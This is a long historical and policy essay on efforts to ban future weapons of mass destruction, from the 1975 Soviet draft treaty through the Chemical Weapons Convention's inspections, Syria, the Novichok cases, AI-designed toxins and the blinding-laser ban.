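Malta took up the question of future weapons in 1969, two years after it raised the military use of the seabed at the UN. It asked about particular technologies, and the General Assembly responded with two resolutions. One invited the disarmament conference in Geneva to consider nuclear weapons with enhanced radiation and radiological warfare, which means spreading radioactive material to harm people. The other recommended a study of military lasers. In 1970 the Netherlands wrote papers on both subjects, concluding that radiological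 warfare did not seem to have much practical significance and that laser weapons did not yet need attention. The conference accepted these conclusions and agreed to follow further developments.

### The draft of September 1975

Andrei Gromyko, who had argued against the Baruch Plan in 1946, was Soviet foreign minister by 1975. In a letter to the Secretary-General, published as the United Nations' *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1975), he warned that scientists could now create weapons "even more dangerous than nuclear weapons" and that no agreement dealt with this. He attached a draft treaty of nine articles.

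Under Article I, each party would promise "not to develop or manufacture" new types or systems of weapons of mass destruction, including any that used the latest achievements of science. The draft left the list of these weapons blank, with a note in brackets that negotiators would fill it in.

The same article would have required the parties to negotiate "with a view to extending the prohibition" to any new area of weapons development that emerged after the treaty took effect. This clause comes closer than anything in the earlier treaties to a standing practice of banning weapons as they appear. But the draft did not assign anyone to watch for new weapons, set a timetable for the talks, or require the parties to reach an agreement.

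Article VI, on amendments, weakened the clause further. An amendment needed acceptance by a majority of the parties, including all the depositary governments, which would keep the treaty's records but were not named in the draft. Even then, it would bind only the parties that accepted it. A country already working on a new weapon could therefore decline an amendment banning it and continue its work.

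Article I also did not forbid countries from holding or using the weapons, so the draft fell short of a total ban. A country that had finished building a weapon before joining could apparently have kept it. But the parties would have promised not to help anyone else with forbidden work, and Article II would have required them to prevent such work on their own territory.

Article III largely copied the Biological Weapons Convention's procedure for suspected violations, in which parties consult one another and can then complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The draft did not provide for inspectors, but it promised help to any party that the Council found to be endangered by a violation.

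Article IV protected the right to use scientific discoveries "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and called for cooperation in such use. Gromyko insisted that the treaty must not hold back economic or scientific progress. The draft did not explain how anyone would tell whether work was peaceful, a serious omission in a treaty on technologies that do not exist yet.

Article V committed the parties to negotiate in good faith on the arms race and general disarmament, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty had. Under Article VII, also taken from that treaty, the agreement would last indefinitely, but a party could leave with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A rival's breakthrough in a new weapon would be an obvious example. The last two articles dealt with formalities such as ratification and the official languages.

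### One general treaty or many specific ones

The UN General Assembly (1975) adopted a resolution on the proposal that December and annexed the Soviet draft to it. Some countries welcomed the idea. Many Western delegations said the draft's scope was unclear and that they wanted a preliminary study before discussing a treaty.

In Geneva the following year, Soviet diplomats argued for a general ban that would cover new weapons while they were still at the research or experimental stage. They tried to define "new" weapons as those based on physical, chemical or biological principles different from those of existing weapons of mass destruction. Their possible examples were rays that affect the blood and the fluid inside cells, infrasound (sound too low to hear) that damages internal organs or changes behaviour, and genetic weapons that interfere with heredity.

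Western governments preferred to deal with scientific developments as they arose. They pointed out that some of the weapons the Soviet Union described belonged to existing categories. A germ with altered genes, for example, already fell under the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States wanted separate agreements, each with a definite scope and adequate verification.

The Soviet Union submitted a revised draft in 1977, with an annex that at last named some weapons. Zaleski gives four types, all of which act on living targets:

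- radiological weapons, which disperse radioactive material;
- beams of charged or neutral particles;
- infrasonic weapons, which use acoustic waves;
- weapons that use electromagnetic radiation.

The list no longer included genetic weapons. In the same years, Soviet scientists were secretly working on engineered germs, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

The annex did not satisfy the Western states, because the treaty would still have covered unspecified future weapons. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions in 1977, one from the Eastern European states in favour of a general treaty and one from the Western states in favour of agreements on specific weapons as they were identified. It did the same in 1978.

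The Soviet side had the better argument about timing, since some country has probably started work on a new weapon by the time others can identify it. The Western reply was stronger on compliance, because a government can hardly order its laboratories to avoid a weapon that nobody has described, and other governments can hardly check that the laboratories are avoiding it.

The Biological Weapons Convention also covers unknown weapons, but only within biology, where an official can ask whether someone holds a microbe for a peaceful purpose. Under the Soviet draft, an official would have had to predict whether an experiment in any branch of science would lead to something as destructive as an existing weapon of mass destruction.

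The Eastern European states also proposed a ban on a specific weapon in March 1978, with a draft treaty against neutron weapons, small nuclear warheads that kill mainly by radiation rather than blast. The United States was planning to produce them for use in Europe. The draft named a specific weapon, as Western governments had recommended, but it was aimed at one side's weapon. President Carter postponed production that April for other reasons, including disagreement among his allies, and President Reagan ordered it in 1981.

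The two camps reached a compromise in June 1978, at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. The final document called for "effective measures" to prevent the emergence of new weapons of mass destruction based on new scientific principles. Efforts to prohibit such weapons "should be appropriately pursued", which suited Moscow, and specific agreements "could be concluded" on particular types that might be identified, which suited Washington. The document also kept the question "under continuing review". Both camps could accept this wording because neither had to change its position, and delegates in Geneva repeated their old arguments the next year.

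Moscow had meanwhile suggested a group of government experts to study where new weapons might come from. In 1980 it again asked for a group, this time to draft the general treaty, consider special agreements and follow new developments. The group would have provided a modest form of the permanent monitoring that the 1975 draft lacked. Other delegations suggested a one-off expert study instead, and the conference could not agree on either. In 1981 experts from several countries told the delegates that they knew of no new weapons of mass destruction and that the chance of anyone developing one remained controversial.

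### The radiological weapons talks

Only radiological weapons reached serious treaty negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed them privately since 1977, and in July 1979 they submitted a joint proposal for a treaty against developing, producing, stockpiling or using them. The special session had already called for such a treaty. The prospects looked good because the two superpowers agreed, no army was known to have the weapons, and they were on the 1948 list.

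The draft text that a working group considered in 1983 defined the weapon as any device "specifically designed" to spread radioactive material in order to cause destruction, damage or injury through the radiation it gives off as it decays. The definition also covered radioactive material prepared for that purpose. People now call such a device a dirty bomb.

Some countries resisted the joint proposal because they thought its subject too narrow. Some wanted to ban every weapon that uses radiation, or to add commitments on nuclear disarmament. Their position was understandable, since the two sponsors were asking them to help ban a weapon nobody wanted while keeping thousands of nuclear warheads themselves.

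Sweden pointed out that an attacker could contaminate a large area without a radiological weapon by bombing a nuclear power station. In 1981 it proposed banning attacks on civilian nuclear installations. Israel's air raid on an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad that June convinced some delegations that such a ban was urgent, but others objected that a larger treaty would take longer to negotiate.

Delegates then spent years arguing over whether to combine the two subjects. They separated the subjects in 1982, recombined them in 1984 and separated them again in 1987. They also could not agree on which facilities to protect. The options included all nuclear facilities, only civilian ones, only those in developing countries without nuclear weapons, only those above a certain size, and only those under international safeguards.

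By 1992 the draft treaty on radiological weapons was at an advanced stage, but delegates still had not agreed on its scope or definitions. The committee recommended that the conference, by then called the Conference on Disarmament, re-establish the committee the following year, but the conference never did so.

Germany tried to revive the subject in 2002 because the September 2001 attacks had made governments worry about terrorists with dirty bombs. The attempt produced no result, and discussions from 2006 onwards were inconclusive. In 2023 a new resolution on "Prohibiting the use of radiological weapons" came before the United Nations General Assembly. Its title refers only to use, whereas the 1979 proposal would also have banned development and possession.

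The talks show that a clear subject and agreement between the two strongest powers are not enough to produce a treaty. The weapon mattered so little that nobody was in a hurry to finish one, and countries with other concerns had no reason to drop them.

### The General Assembly resolutions

The general proposal faded more slowly. The General Assembly passed a resolution on new weapons of mass destruction every year from 1975 through 1988. It passed none in 1989, which Zaleski attributes to declining interest after the conference turned to radiological weapons.

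In October 1990, the Soviet Union and seven other countries returned to the subject with a draft resolution, the United Nations' *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1990). Under it, the Conference on Disarmament would keep the question under review, with help from experts where appropriate, and recommend negotiations on "the identified types of such weapons" when necessary. The sponsors no longer asked for a general treaty, and their new approach was essentially what Western governments had wanted since 1976. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 4 December 1990, according to the UN's record of the decision.

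Belarus co-sponsored the 1990 text as a Soviet republic. It later took over the resolution and now presents it every three years. A United Nations table for 2023 lists Belarus as the main sponsor. The great majority of states support the resolution, although the United States has at times voted against it.

The latest vote took place in autumn 2026 in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament before the General Assembly decides. SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, from Belarusian state media, reports that 177 countries supported the text. Russia, China, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among about 20 co-sponsors. The Belarusian foreign ministry took the result as proof of the proposal's universal appeal. The committee voted on the text instead of adopting it by consensus, so at least one delegation was probably unwilling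 to let it pass without a vote.

Such a vote is weak evidence that 177 governments would sign a ban, because the resolution asks very little of them and is one of many they vote on. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted 72 disarmament texts in two meetings, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The resolution also depends on the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. In discussions after 2006, its members wanted to keep new weapons of mass destruction on the agenda but saw no prospect of substantive work on them.

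### Outer space, the seabed and the environment

The Soviet draft failed in a period when governments agreed fairly easily on three other early bans. Each of those bans covered a place or a technique that negotiators could describe.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, installing them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them elsewhere in space. Because it uses the general term "weapons of mass destruction", it covers future weapons as well as existing ones. This open-ended wording caused little trouble because the treaty does not stop countries from developing such weapons on Earth. Missiles may also carry warheads through space on the way to a target, so the superpowers did not have to change their main nuclear forces.

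Countries that depended on satellites had some reason to want the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because using such weapons there would put their own satellites at considerable risk. In July 1962, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific damaged several satellites, including American and British ones. The Soviet Union nevertheless developed a missile in the late 1960s that would send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. American officials decided that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete a full orbit.

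The 1967 Outer Space Treaty became important again in 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit. Russia denied this. The treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them for that purpose. In April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have urged countries not to develop such weapons. That November, the First Committee approved a text on weapons of mass destruction in space, with 159 countries in favour, five against and six abstaining, according to a United Nations table.

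The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans countries from fixing nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, or structures for launching or storing them to the ocean floor more than twelve miles from a country's coast. The Soviet Union had first proposed banning all military uses of the seabed. The United States refused, partly because it had listening devices there to track Soviet submarines. The treaty does not restrict submarines, which can carry nuclear missiles and are much harder to find than a fixed launcher. Parties may observe one another's activities on the seabed, arrange an inspection together if they still have doubts, and take a serious case to the Security Council.

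The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, came after weather modification had already been used as a weapon. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia to prolong the monsoon and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The Soviet Union brought the subject to the UN in 1974, and in August 1975, a month before Gromyko's letter, it and the United States submitted identical drafts of the convention.

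The convention prohibits hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators agreed that widespread meant several hundred square kilometres and long-lasting meant months, or about a season. They gave artificial earthquakes, tidal waves and changes in climate as examples. The convention restricts only use, so armies may still study and possess such techniques. Cloud seeding on a small enough scale would also remain lawful.

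None of the three treaties took away anything the superpowers badly wanted, which helps explain why they passed. But the 1975 Soviet draft did not threaten an existing arsenal either. The main difference is that a government could work out what it would give up by signing one of the narrower treaties, but not by signing the Soviet draft, because that depended on discoveries nobody had made.

### Exotic weapons and cheap insurance

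Zaleski concludes that diplomats spent decades on weapons that turned out to be impractical. As engineers ran into difficulties with the more exotic ideas, people began to doubt their military value, until only radiological weapons were left on the list. These would be nearly useless against an army, because they disable soldiers slowly and contaminate ground that the attacker may want to cross. Zaleski also cites the seabed and environmental treaties, which governments practically forgot after a few review conferences. He questions whether the subject should stay on the conference's agenda.

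A supporter of early bans could reply that they impose little burden and, like fire insurance, are worth having even if the danger never comes. A treaty that countries never need to invoke may have been pointless, or it may have kept them from becoming interested in the weapon, and an outside observer could not tell which.

A ban prevents little if few want the weapon. Zaleski argues convincingly that this was true of radiological weapons. Iraq tested radiological bombs in 1987 and gave them up because they produced too little radiation. The only attempted use that Zaleski found was in November 1995, when Chechen militants left a small amount of caesium-137 in a Moscow park without dispersing it. The seabed treaty probably prevented little, since submarines were already a better place for missiles. The space treaty is different because the Soviet Union built a weapon that came close to violating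 it, and the United States now fears another.

Governments negotiated each of the three narrow treaties in a few years, whereas the radiological talks lasted more than a decade and produced no treaty. But it's hard to show that those talks displaced better work, because the same conference finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992.

Sceptical experts can also be wrong. In 1970 the conference saw no need to consider laser weapons, but in 1995 governments banned lasers that blind people. Armed forces have since developed microwave weapons for use against drones and crowds. These weapons use electromagnetic radiation, which was on the Soviet list of 1977, but they are far less destructive than an atomic bomb. The list was therefore a better guide to future technology than to future weapons of mass destruction.

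The insurance argument is therefore reasonable for a narrow ban that diplomats can finish quickly, but much weaker for a general one. Insurance helps only if it covers the loss that occurs, and the Soviet annex would not have covered computer attacks or AI because neither acts directly on living targets.

### Drone swarms under the 1975 draft

The wider promise in Article I was supposed to cover whatever the list missed, which might have included a swarm of lethal drones. Suppose a country builds 10,000 small drones, each carrying a small explosive charge, that find and attack people without further human action. If half of them each kill one person, the swarm kills 5,000 people.

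A government without such drones could argue that the swarm is a new weapon of mass destruction because its effect would be comparable to that of lethal chemical weapons, which are on the 1948 list. Iraq's gas attack on the town of Halabja in 1988 killed about 5,000 people, by common estimates. Article I also mentioned weapons that use the latest achievements of science, which would seem to include AI.

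The country with the drones could answer that its weapon is a large number of ordinary explosives. American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, mostly with incendiary bombs, and the 1948 commission left incendiary bombs off its list. If the number of deaths were enough to make something a weapon of mass destruction, a large fleet of bombers would be one too.

The 1976 Soviet explanation would support that answer. Small explosives and propellers do not rely on a new physical, chemical or biological principle. The software that picks the targets is new, but it is doubtful that it counts as such a principle. The draft's phrase "new systems of such weapons" would not settle the matter, because "such weapons" refers back to weapons of mass destruction.

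Nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition may help establish whether a drone is autonomous, but a single autonomous drone that can kill one person is not a weapon of mass destruction. Countries would still have to decide how many drones a swarm needs to count as one, and whether to include drones in a warehouse or only those that can fly together.

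They would also disagree about when the violation began. A company could develop software to coordinate thousands of drones for light shows or searching forests after a fire, and Article IV would protect that work. An army could later add explosives and a program to recognise people. By the time other governments had evidence of this, the army's country might already have built its swarm, and Article I did not forbid keeping or using one.

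The other governments could take their complaint to the Security Council, but the country could veto an inquiry if it were a permanent member. Otherwise, the Council would still have to decide whether the treaty covered drone swarms, which it did not mention. More likely, the parties would treat the drones as a new area of weapons development and open negotiations on extending the ban. The country could take part in these talks, reject the resulting amendment and keep building drones without breaking the treaty.

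## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a total ban with inspectors, 1993 to 2026

While the talks on radiological weapons dragged on, the same conference in Geneva negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, a total ban with inspectors to check compliance. Countries began signing it in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997 with 87 members. By the end of 2025 it had 193. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

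This ban came long after armies began using gas in 1915, and after Iraq had used it heavily against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. The two largest owners, the United States and the Soviet Union, had been losing interest in their stocks. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the old American weapons in 1985, and in 1990 the two countries agreed to stop making new ones. Both could still rely on nuclear weapons, as the United States could when it gave up germ weapons in 1969.

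The convention applies the same rules to every member. The Japan Times' *Containing chemical weapons* (2006) contrasted it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty on this point, arguing that the convention does not create "chemical apartheid".

### A ban by purpose, inspections by list

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. In Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, acquire, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. They may not make military preparations to use them or help anyone else break the ban. They must destroy the weapons they have and destroy or convert the factories that made them.

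Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty has a general-purpose criterion. It counts as a chemical weapon any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on living processes, unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that suit that purpose. A city can keep chlorine to purify its water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a village. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, testing protective equipment and law enforcement.

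Inspectors can't track every poisonous substance, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, explains that negotiators chose the chemicals by their toxicity, their history as weapons and their commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

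The schedules determine what companies must report and what inspectors routinely check, but they do not limit the ban.

Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts report them to their government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must report too, because their equipment might be able to make weapons. Inspectors visit some of these sites, compare the equipment and records with what was reported, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They seldom need laboratory work. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and only six missions to take and analyse samples.

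Inspectors had completed 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). Given the pace since then, the total is now probably around 5,000. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would return the annual number to its level before the Covid-19 pandemic. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification.

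### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only sites a government has declared, so the convention also allows challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse.

In 1984 the American vice president, George H. W. Bush, proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice. Many people in Washington expected the Soviet Union to reject the proposal. When Soviet diplomats accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, American officials had to seriously consider letting foreigners inspect secret American sites. In 1991 the United States asked for weaker terms.

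The final rules are a compromise between surprising the accused country and protecting its secrets. The country gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours after they enter the country, and they can then monitor vehicles leaving the site. But it can keep them outside until 108 hours after they enter the country. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless the country agrees to more.

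Under a procedure called managed access, the inspectors and their hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see. The hosts can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. They can also limit the analysis of samples to whether relevant chemicals are present. If the hosts withhold something, they must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is unrelated to chemical weapons.

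Challenge inspections are hard for a great power to block. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes that the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority. An accused country would therefore need 31 votes, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention a permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation with its own veto.

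Even so, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because a request is risky for the accuser. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused country may demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can also claim that it has been cleared. Inspectors could miss a real violation, because several days is long enough to move a small stock or clean a laboratory.

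Article IX also encourages members to consult one another whenever possible before requesting a challenge inspection, and governments have usually preferred to raise their suspicions in private. The long disuse of these inspections has probably made members more reluctant to request one, since the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies missed a good opportunity to request such an inspection in April 2018. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, they bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors had visited one of these, a research centre at Barzah, the previous November and reported nothing inconsistent with the convention. A challenge inspection might have shown whether the allies were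 right about Barzah, but it would not have punished Syria for Douma, which was a large part of what they wanted.

### Destroying the declared weapons

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Members also declared 97 former production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use, according to India's NACWC. The OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction sites.

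The work took much longer than planned. The original deadline was 2007, and members extended it to 2012 for the largest stockpiles. Chemical weapons are dangerous to burn or neutralise, and people living near the plants worried about accidents and pollution. The Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) records that diplomats were already discussing what to do if Russia and the United States missed the second deadline. Both did miss it, but in 2011 the other members had voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let them finish under closer reporting.

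Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, and the United States finished on 7 July 2023. The delay was embarrassing, but inspectors at the plants let other countries see that the work was continuing. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a weapon of mass destruction under international inspection.

Some older weapons remain. Japan is still recovering shells that its army left in China before 1945. By October 2025 teams there had dug up 170,762 items, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 133,659.

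The 2023 figure also covers only what governments chose to declare, and Syria had not declared everything.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. UN investigators were already in the city to examine earlier reports, including an attack near Aleppo that had probably killed twenty people. They confirmed that someone had used sarin in Ghouta. But their leader later wrote in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that the job was to investigate the allegations critically, "not to find a perpetrator".

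Syria was outside the convention at the time. It joined that autumn under Russian and American pressure, to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation shipped the last of them out of the country in June 2014. Removing so much from a country at war was a considerable achievement, but Syrian helicopters had begun dropping chlorine before the removal was finished.

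Syria's use of chemical weapons after joining the convention was the hardest test the treaty had faced. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014, but its mandate was to establish whether an attack had happened, not who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN team to identify the attackers. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and blamed the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017.

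Members of the convention then got around the veto by voting 82 to 24, in June 2018, to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its new team could not enter the country, so it relied on interviews, laboratory results, satellite images, flight observations and remains of munitions. In April 2020 the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

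The team published its fifth report in January 2026. The team found that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder near Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. Across its five reports, it has investigated seven attacks, blaming the Syrian government for six and the Islamic State group for one.

The punishment was slow and mild. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the 2017 attacks and the places where it had made them. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its voting rights and its right to hold office in the organisation. This was the first time they had done so to any member, but losing these rights mattered little to a government fighting for survival. The air strikes of 2017 and 2018 were a harsher penalty, but the convention did not provide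 for them, and Syria continued to hide part of its programme.

Inspectors had reported since 2014 that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme was incomplete, but for a decade they had no means of making the government disclose the rest. Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, they have been able to check their suspicions. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that site visits, documents and interviews have confirmed that the declaration was incomplete, and that the old government deliberately left out important parts of the programme.

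More than 100 locations may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program. As of March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had identified in Syria's declarations were still unresolved, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier. Syrian officials said the cylinders had reportedly gone to a scrapyard for destruction, and opened an investigation.

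Members restored Syria's voting rights in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Lack of money may now be the main obstacle. The OPCW relies mostly on voluntary contributions for its work in Syria, and it had to use up its cash reserve in October 2025 because members paid late. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Erath (2026) points out in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 despite the ban.

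### New nerve agents and an old ban

During the Cold War, Soviet chemists secretly developed a new group of nerve agents, usually called Novichoks. A Russian chemist revealed the programme in 1992, but Russia never declared the agents to the OPCW and negotiators did not put them on the convention's schedules. The convention still banned them from 1997, because it covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. Inspectors on routine visits had no particular reason to look for them, and Western governments were reluctant to discuss them in public, partly because they feared helping others make them.

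On 4 March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both survived, as did a police officer who was also poisoned. In June a local man found a perfume bottle containing the agent and gave it to Dawn Sturgess, who died in July. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, but the organisation did not say who had made it.

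British police used camera footage and travel records to identify the suspects, and prosecutors have charged three Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies involvement and has not handed them over. More than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats in 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

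Members also decided to put such agents on Schedule 1. They can change the schedules through a faster procedure than the one for the convention's basic rules, without every country having to ratify a new treaty. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed two families of chemicals, and the Executive Council recommended adding them in January 2019. That October, the Council recommended a shortened version of a separate Russian proposal.

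On 27 November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first made to the schedules. They required countries to declare the agents, keep within the one-tonne limit and accept inspections of the places that made them, but did not make the agents any more illegal than before.

The new lists were out of date within three months. On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia and was soon in hospital in Berlin. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok agent. The OPCW's own tests confirmed a nerve agent that was similar to the ones member states had just added to the schedules but was not itself listed.

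If the ban had depended only on lists, Russia could have argued that the substance was lawful. The general-purpose criterion ruled out that argument, because poisoning a politician is not a permitted purpose, but it helped much less in proving who had done it. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a research institute. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally questioned Russia through the convention's consultation procedure, and Russia replied with questions of its own. Fifty-five members criticised Russia in a joint statement that autumn, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, a report on the members' annual conference, but none of them asked for a challenge inspection.

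Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that samples from his body contained a deadly toxin first found in a South American frog. Russia rejects the accusation. The toxin is not on the schedules either, but the OPCW's director-general said that using any toxic chemical to kill people makes it a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

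### Law enforcement and the war in Ukraine

The exception for law enforcement has caused more trouble. The convention lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas, whose effects soon wear off, but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful anaesthetics into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Russia called the operation law enforcement, and the treaty did not clearly forbid using such drugs for that purpose.

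On 1 December 2021 members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that law enforcement use of aerosolized chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the convention. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that such drugs are not riot control agents, because they can do serious and lasting harm. Russia and some other opponents objected that the decision amounted to changing the treaty by majority vote. The decision clarified the rule, but the governments most likely to want these weapons have not accepted it, and they can reject an interpretation more easily than an amendment.

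Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemicals in their war. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW examined samples from the front and published reports in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. In each case, two laboratories independently found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades or soil. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and OPCW staff confirmed that the chain of custody was intact. The OPCW did not determine who had used the gas, because Ukraine had asked it only to help identify the chemicals, and its members have authorized it to name attackers only in Syria.

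The United States went further in May 2024 and accused Russia of using tear gas and a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies the accusations. Western governments have imposed sanctions on Russian military units and officials. Members of the convention had already declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council in November 2023.

Tear gas is far less deadly than sarin, but soldiers can use it to drive people out of a trench into gunfire. It is also hard to control, because a country must declare which riot control agents it holds but doesn't have to accept regular inspections of them. The OPCW's staff also can't open an investigation on their own. The director-general said this in March 2026 about reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, where no member had yet made a sufficiently substantiated request for further action.

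### Poisons designed by computer

Members took more than a year and a half after the Salisbury poisoning to add four entries to Schedule 1. In March 2022, the researchers from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published their AI search for toxic molecules, which had produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. They had run the search for a Swiss conference on how new science might affect the chemical and biological weapons conventions.

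The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Software can wrongly predict that a molecule will be poisonous, and many of the candidates might be unstable or very difficult to produce. The experiment showed that finding candidates had become easy, but anyone who wanted to turn one into a weapon would still need ingredients, equipment and chemical skill.

No committee could list new molecules at that speed. But the convention's definition already covers all of them. The ban also includes development, so a government that used such software to design a weapon would probably violate it before making anything. Verification is the weak point, because a computer search leaves nothing for an inspector to find at a chemical plant.

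The OPCW has responded mainly by studying the subject. In December 2024 its director-general set up a temporary working group on AI, whose topics included automated laboratories and software that predicts molecular properties. It produced two reports in 2025 and a final one in early 2026. The organisation has also held meetings on AI in Morocco and China, made new technology a regular item on the Executive Council's agenda, and proposed a new post for AI and data science. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed its scientific advisers' recommendations on emerging technologies.

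None of this has yet given inspectors new powers. In November 2025 the director-general warned members that technology now lets people develop and make toxic chemicals without any OPCW verification, and urged them to treat the problem as a priority.

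## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: one early ban agreed, one stalled, 1995 to 2026

In Vienna on 13 October 1995, governments adopted a ban on lasers built to blind people, before anyone had confirmed the use of such a weapon in war. By contrast, they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, nearly eighty years after the chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915. The laser ban took effect in July 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined it, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel.

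The ban on blinding lasers is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that deals with particular weapons in separate protocols. Members may not use laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if the weapons have other combat functions, or transfer them to any government or armed group.

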